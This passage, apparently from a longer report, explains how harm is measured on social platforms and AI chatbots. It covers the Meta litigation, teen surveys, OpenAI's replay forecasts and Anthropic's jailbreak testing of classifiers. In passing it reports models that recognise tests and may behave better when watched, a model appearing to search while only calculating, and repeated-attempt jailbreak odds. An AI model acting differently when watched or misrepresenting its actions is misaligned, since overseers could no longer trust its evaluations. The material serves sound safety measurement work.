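In the states' federal case, Meta asked the court to reject their claims without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused and let the deception claims proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), filed on June 29. The states had offered evidence of more than 100 allegedly deceptive statements, and one that a jury could reasonably find deceptive was enough for the claims to proceed.

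In the order, the judge did not rule on whether any particular statement was deceptive, because neither side had told her exactly which statements the states were relying on. The four she quoted from the briefs all concerned whether Meta's products were addictive or designed to keep people using them. At this stage, a judge also has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants a trial.

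Meta argued that a statement has to be false to be deceptive. The states replied that, in at least some of them, a statement only has to be likely to mislead. Publishing an accurate prevalence figure could break the law only under the states' reading. Gonzalez Rogers didn't need to choose between the two readings in the order, because she found that a jury could reasonably conclude that Meta's statements about addiction were false.

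About a week later, she ruled that four states could present a jury with evidence that Meta had made false statements about its content moderation, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). Section 230 is the US law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. She did not rule on whether Meta's statements were false.

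On March 24, 2026, a jury in New Mexico's own case found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users about the safety of its platforms, with a penalty of $375 million (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) describes the verdict as a finding that the company's products harm children. The finding that Meta misled people about safety was general, so the verdict should not be cited as a ruling on its prevalence figures.

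The federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who had made the company's internal survey public in 2023, was an important witness. He testified that Meta's own studies showed that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

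Meta settled in the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of it only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement on August 26 (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

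Meta's settlement did not resolve whether its prevalence reports were deceptive. The main terms limit teenagers' daily and late-night use, restrict notifications, and require age checks, stronger parental tools and an option to switch off personalised feeds. None of these terms changes how Meta calculates or publishes prevalence.

The independent auditor is the provision most relevant to measurement. Meta and a committee of state attorneys general will choose the auditor together, and the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor will assess how effective the safety features are as well as whether Meta has introduced them, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

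Some of those features are content controls meant to protect teenagers from bullying and from material about eating disorders and self-harm. To judge whether the controls work, the auditor will need a measure of what teenagers experience, which Meta's global prevalence figures won't provide. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies how platforms work, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents may never see the results.

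### Asking teenagers directly

Researchers outside the companies have started to run their own version of Meta's internal survey. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. Over the previous four weeks, 44.3% reported witnessing harassment, online or offline, and 29.6% reported experiencing it.

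Several harms were much more common online.

| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Received or saw unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Saw violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Saw content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Prevalence doesn't include the comparison in the offline column. If teenagers saw self-harm content just as often away from their phones, a safer filter's score would overstate how much it protects them. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the app for disrupted sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users, 11.3% of people who sent text messages and 0.6% of email users. Neither prevalence nor per-item accuracy can measure lost sleep as a harm, because a person can stay up late watching videos that break no rule.

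Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, describe the study as a *JAMA Pediatrics* paper and plan to repeat the survey regularly. They hope that published results will push platforms to compete on safety, the way crash-test ratings pushed carmakers. Haidt thinks social media is a leading cause of teenagers' poor mental health, while Hancock thinks it is one of many contributing factors, but they agree that the public lacks the data to compare platforms.

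The sample is still too small to detect small differences. With 482 respondents, the margin of error on the 44.3% is at least four percentage points. If 200 of the teenagers used an app and 10% of them reported some harm on it, the margin would also be about four points, so an app with a true rate of 7% could look worse than one with a true rate of 12%. A company can measure prevalence far more precisely because it has billions of views to sample from.

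Self-reports also have errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix. People forget minor incidents and tend to place memorable earlier ones inside the period they are asked about. Two teenagers may see the same exchange and disagree about whether it was harassment or a joke. Respondents may not remember which app they saw something on, particularly when the same clip circulates on several.

Reported harm also depends on how the question is worded. In *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) asked 1,458 American teenagers how the apps affected them. According to PetaPixel's *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn’t Particularly Harming Them* (2026), only about one in ten thought the platforms had hurt their well-being, although 37% of TikTok users said the app disturbed their sleep.

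Those answers are consistent with the ones Lee and colleagues collected. A teenager can see someone being harassed and feel no worse for it. Another may be sleeping badly and growing anxious without connecting either problem to a phone. A survey that counts incidents therefore overstates harm if most incidents do little damage, while one that asks people how they were affected understates it if they don't notice the damage.

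Surveys and prevalence would be more informative if researchers could link them. A platform could ask a random sample of users what had upset them that week and, with their permission, have reviewers look at what they had seen. If most of the upsetting posts broke no rule, Tennessee's explanation for the gap on Instagram would be right. If most broke a rule, the gap would come mainly from the difference between counting views and counting people.

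## Filters on chatbots and image generators

A chatbot's reply normally goes only to the person who asked for it, while a post on a social network may have one viewer or a million. If every item gets one view, view-weighted recall equals item recall. On a chatbot, filter A from the earlier comparison would do better than filter B on both measures, because it catches 955 of the 1,010 violating items and filter B catches only 609.

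Relative reach is 1 for the same reason, so it drops out of the formula for prevalence. Prevalence is then the share of replies that would be violating without the filter, multiplied by the share of those that the filter lets through. The company still has to choose what to count, because replies come in conversations, and some people have many more conversations than others.

### Messages, conversations and users

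A company can state prevalence on a chatbot in three ways:

- **Per message:** the share of all messages that are violating.
- **Per conversation:** the share of conversations with at least one violating message.
- **Per user:** the share of people active in some period who had at least one such conversation.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week. Each has ten conversations of ten replies, which makes 10 million conversations and 100 million replies. Ten thousand of these replies are violating.

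| Who gets the 10,000 violating replies | Share of replies | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people get one each | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 people get ten each, all in one conversation | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 people get 100 each, in all their conversations | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The share of users varies a hundredfold while the share of replies stays the same. The share of users also tends to grow over longer periods, as it does on a social network.

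OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both users and messages for three kinds of conversation.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure how often conversations become sensitive, not how often ChatGPT handles them badly. A rate of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

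Together, the two columns show how concentrated the messages are:

flagged messages per affected user = messages per user × share of messages ÷ share of users

If the average user sent 50 messages a week, people with signs of psychosis or mania would have sent about seven messages each showing those signs, on average, and people with signs of emotional reliance about ten. The calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

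OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes tests in which a user's harmful intent becomes clear only over a whole conversation. A filter that judges each message separately could miss such a case, and a prevalence figure based on single messages could leave it out.

### Hard test sets and live traffic

OpenAI's 2025 report also lets readers compare a hard test with live use. For each of the three areas, the company scored its models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. It also estimated how much the rate of bad responses fell in live traffic. The table shows the test scores as failure rates and compares the updated GPT-5 of October 2025 with the version from mid-August.

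| Area | Failures on the hard test | Fall on the hard test | Fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The model improved on every measure, but in two of the three areas it improved much less in live use than on the test. The test and live figures for self-harm match closely, but this may be a coincidence, because the live figure also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced in the same period.

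OpenAI warned that the failure rates on its tests do not represent average traffic. It published how much the live failure rates fell, but not the rates. A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad response.

Even experts often disagree about which responses are bad. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from a newer model than from GPT-4o.

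*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of conversations per month. It concludes that the number of undesired responses has risen because chatbot use has grown faster than the rate of such responses has fallen. That is possible, but the estimate assumes that failure rates from OpenAI's difficult conversations apply to sensitive conversations in general. If the live failure rate fell by 65%, the number of sensitive conversations would have to grow to about 2.9 times its starting level over the same period to cancel the improvement.

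In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that live measurements show how common a risk is, while its offline tests are closer to a worst case. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. Such tests, like Pinterest's expert-labelled set of difficult images, help find weaknesses but can't show how often users encounter them.

### Replaying real conversations

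A company can estimate how often a new model will fail in use before releasing it by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader based on GPT-5 labels it. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies so that the researchers can check the forecast.

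The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The next table compares the live rates with results on OpenAI's hard tests. These tests use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. "Violent wrongdoing" means helping with violence or related crimes.

| Category and models | Live rate per 100,000 replies | Failures on the hard test |
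|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0% → 0% |

For sexual content, the newer model looked safer on the test but produced more violating replies in live use. For violent wrongdoing, the opposite happened. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparisons. The hard tests predicted the direction of change in seven of these, about as often as expected by chance. Replayed conversations predicted it in 12, missing only the rise in sexual content.

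The ratio between the two rates also varies. GPT-5.1's failure rate for hate was about 420 times as high on the test as in live use, and GPT-5.2's failure rate for sexual content was 44 times as high.

Test results for self-harm differ even more from live rates. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested several models on 1,000 self-harm and suicide prompts each. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. In live use, Williams and colleagues found almost no change across the same three generations, with 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0 unsafe replies per 100,000. The two studies defined failure differently, may have used different versions of the models, and used different denominators. If 50 of every 100,000 messages are about suicide and a model answers five of them badly, it fails on 0.005% of all messages and 10% of those about suicide.

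Rates this low are sensitive to grading errors and small samples. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 20,000 would add five per 100,000 to the measured rate. Extremism appears to have risen almost sixfold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but at 0.8 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain only one or two cases.

In a replay, the new model answers messages that users sent to the old one, so a change in what people ask can't be mistaken for a change in the model. Replay shares this advantage over live figures with a randomised holdout. However, it can't show how users will adapt to the new model, and the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious misuse might well prefer one of these.

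OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, although replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

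Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled 99–100% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a conventional test will make it look safer than it is.

Outside researchers can't sample private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimated failure rates were, on average, within about a factor of three of the live rates. The estimates were much less accurate for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, because WildChat contains few such tasks. A company can test agents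 by replaying its own work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model.

### Extra refusals, computing cost and resistance to attack

Some filters target misuse so rare that prevalence is almost useless for judging them. One example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which protect its Claude models and are meant mainly to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

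Anthropic judges these filters by how many ordinary requests they refuse, how much computing they need, and how well they withstand people paid to defeat them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the original version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The first figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

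*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. Testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A "serious weakness" in the table is a method that worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
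|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: prompts and replies checked separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Replies checked together with their prompts | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system adds little computation because its first check reuses calculations that the protected model has already made while writing its reply. This check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more computation, much as a social network's filter passes suspicious posts to reviewers. If the previous generation added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the original version did, the final system would add less than 1%.

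Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate in a month-long shadow run on live traffic, in which the filter recorded what it would have refused without affecting users. The rate was 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so the rate is an upper limit on wrongful refusals as a share of all queries.

The evidence on resistance to attack is less conclusive than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.5 per 100,000, compared with 1.9 for the previous generation. But if the final system had been no better, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The testers' skill and effort also varied, so the attempts aren't equivalent.

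No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Such a method may still exist. Testers in the company's reward programme also found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### When one failure is enough

A person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer. If attempts are independent and each gets past the filter with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one violating post.

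| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

A filter that stops 99% of attempts has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. Reducing the failure rate tenfold means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may stop someone typing by hand, but not someone whose software can make thousands of attempts.

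Prevalence would barely register any of this. Three successes among a billion messages are 0.0000003% of the total.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The formula can overstate the risk, because repeating a prompt that the filter always blocks achieves nothing, or understate it, because attackers learn from failures and share methods that work. A company can lower the risk by limiting each person's attempts. If it bans an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban, but may then open another account.

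A company can test a model against repeated attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attackers that adjusted their approach after each reply, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. A model that withstands 99.9% of independent attempts would pass about 90% of 100-attempt series, but only about 37% of 1,000-attempt series.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a severe failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

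In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The researchers therefore estimate the probability of a harmful output for each test query. They then look at how that probability rises among the riskiest queries and extend the pattern to a much larger number of queries.

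The invented example below shows the pattern they rely on. Its first three rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts.

| Share of queries at or above this risk | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

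As powers of ten, the first three probabilities are 10^−8, 10^−4 and 10^−2. The exponent halves each time queries become ten times rarer, so the next two should be 10^−1 and 10^−0.5. A test with one answer per query would probably have shown no harmful output, but 100,000 queries of the same kind would probably produce at least one.

In general, the method assumes that the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The researchers define a score for each query:

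score = −log(−log(probability of a harmful output))

For the riskiest queries, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Once a company has a probability *p* for every query, including the forecast ones, it can calculate the chance of at least one harmful output. It multiplies the values of 1 − *p* for all the queries and subtracts the product from 1. The repeated-attempt formula is the special case in which every query has the same *p*.

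Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole set of queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they make a model look safe to release.

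A factor of ten is still a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The method assumes that live queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Because determined attackers do, the forecasts are more reliable for many ordinary users than for one skilled person.

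Measuring a very low probability of a harmful answer can take an enormous number of samples, even for one query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by altering the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model gives an answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. Pinterest's system corrects similarly for oversampling risky posts.

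### Grok's images on X

An image generator attached to a social network combines both situations, since one person requests the image but thousands may see it. On December 29, 2025, the social network X let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Independent reported that people could use it to remove clothing from pictures of others or show those people in sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added technical restrictions on January 14.

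Two outside groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). With help from AI, the group classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

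Sampling error for the first estimate is small, about 30,000 images either way. For the images of children, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, in line with YouTube's rule of thumb that 100 violating items are enough for an estimate within 20%. Neither range accounts for classification errors, which may be considerable when a model judges someone's age from a picture.

The New York Times (2026) used a different method, collecting 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model picked out the images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and then people checked a selection. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's sample implied almost 2 million images of women in 11 days, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

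Neither estimate is a violation rate. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, "sexualised" doesn't mean an image broke X's rules or the law, and CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The estimates also can't be used to calculate the filter's recall, because nobody outside the company could count the requests Grok refused.

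Both estimates count images rather than views. Suppose a generator posts 4.6 million images, 3 million of them sexualised, on a network that gets 100 billion views in the same period. If each sexualised image gets ten views, they account for 0.03% of all views. If 1,000 of them get a million views each instead, the share rises to about 1%. In both cases, 65% of the generator's images are sexualised.

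The number of images measures how often the generator's safeguards failed, and the share of views measures how much of what people saw on the network consisted of these images. In the viral case, a filter that blocked 2.9 million of the obscure images would cut the number of sexualised images by 97% but their views by only 3%. Removing the 1,000 viral images after they had spread would have little effect on either figure.

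Neither figure shows how many people appeared in the images, because 500 images could show 500 different women or one woman 500 times.

Blocking an image before the generator returns it has an advantage over removing it from the network afterwards, because a blocked image can't be copied. The restrictions on X did not cover every way of making these images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs after January 14. An image made in the app and sent to a school group chat would not have appeared in CCDH's sample of public posts or in any figure for views on X.
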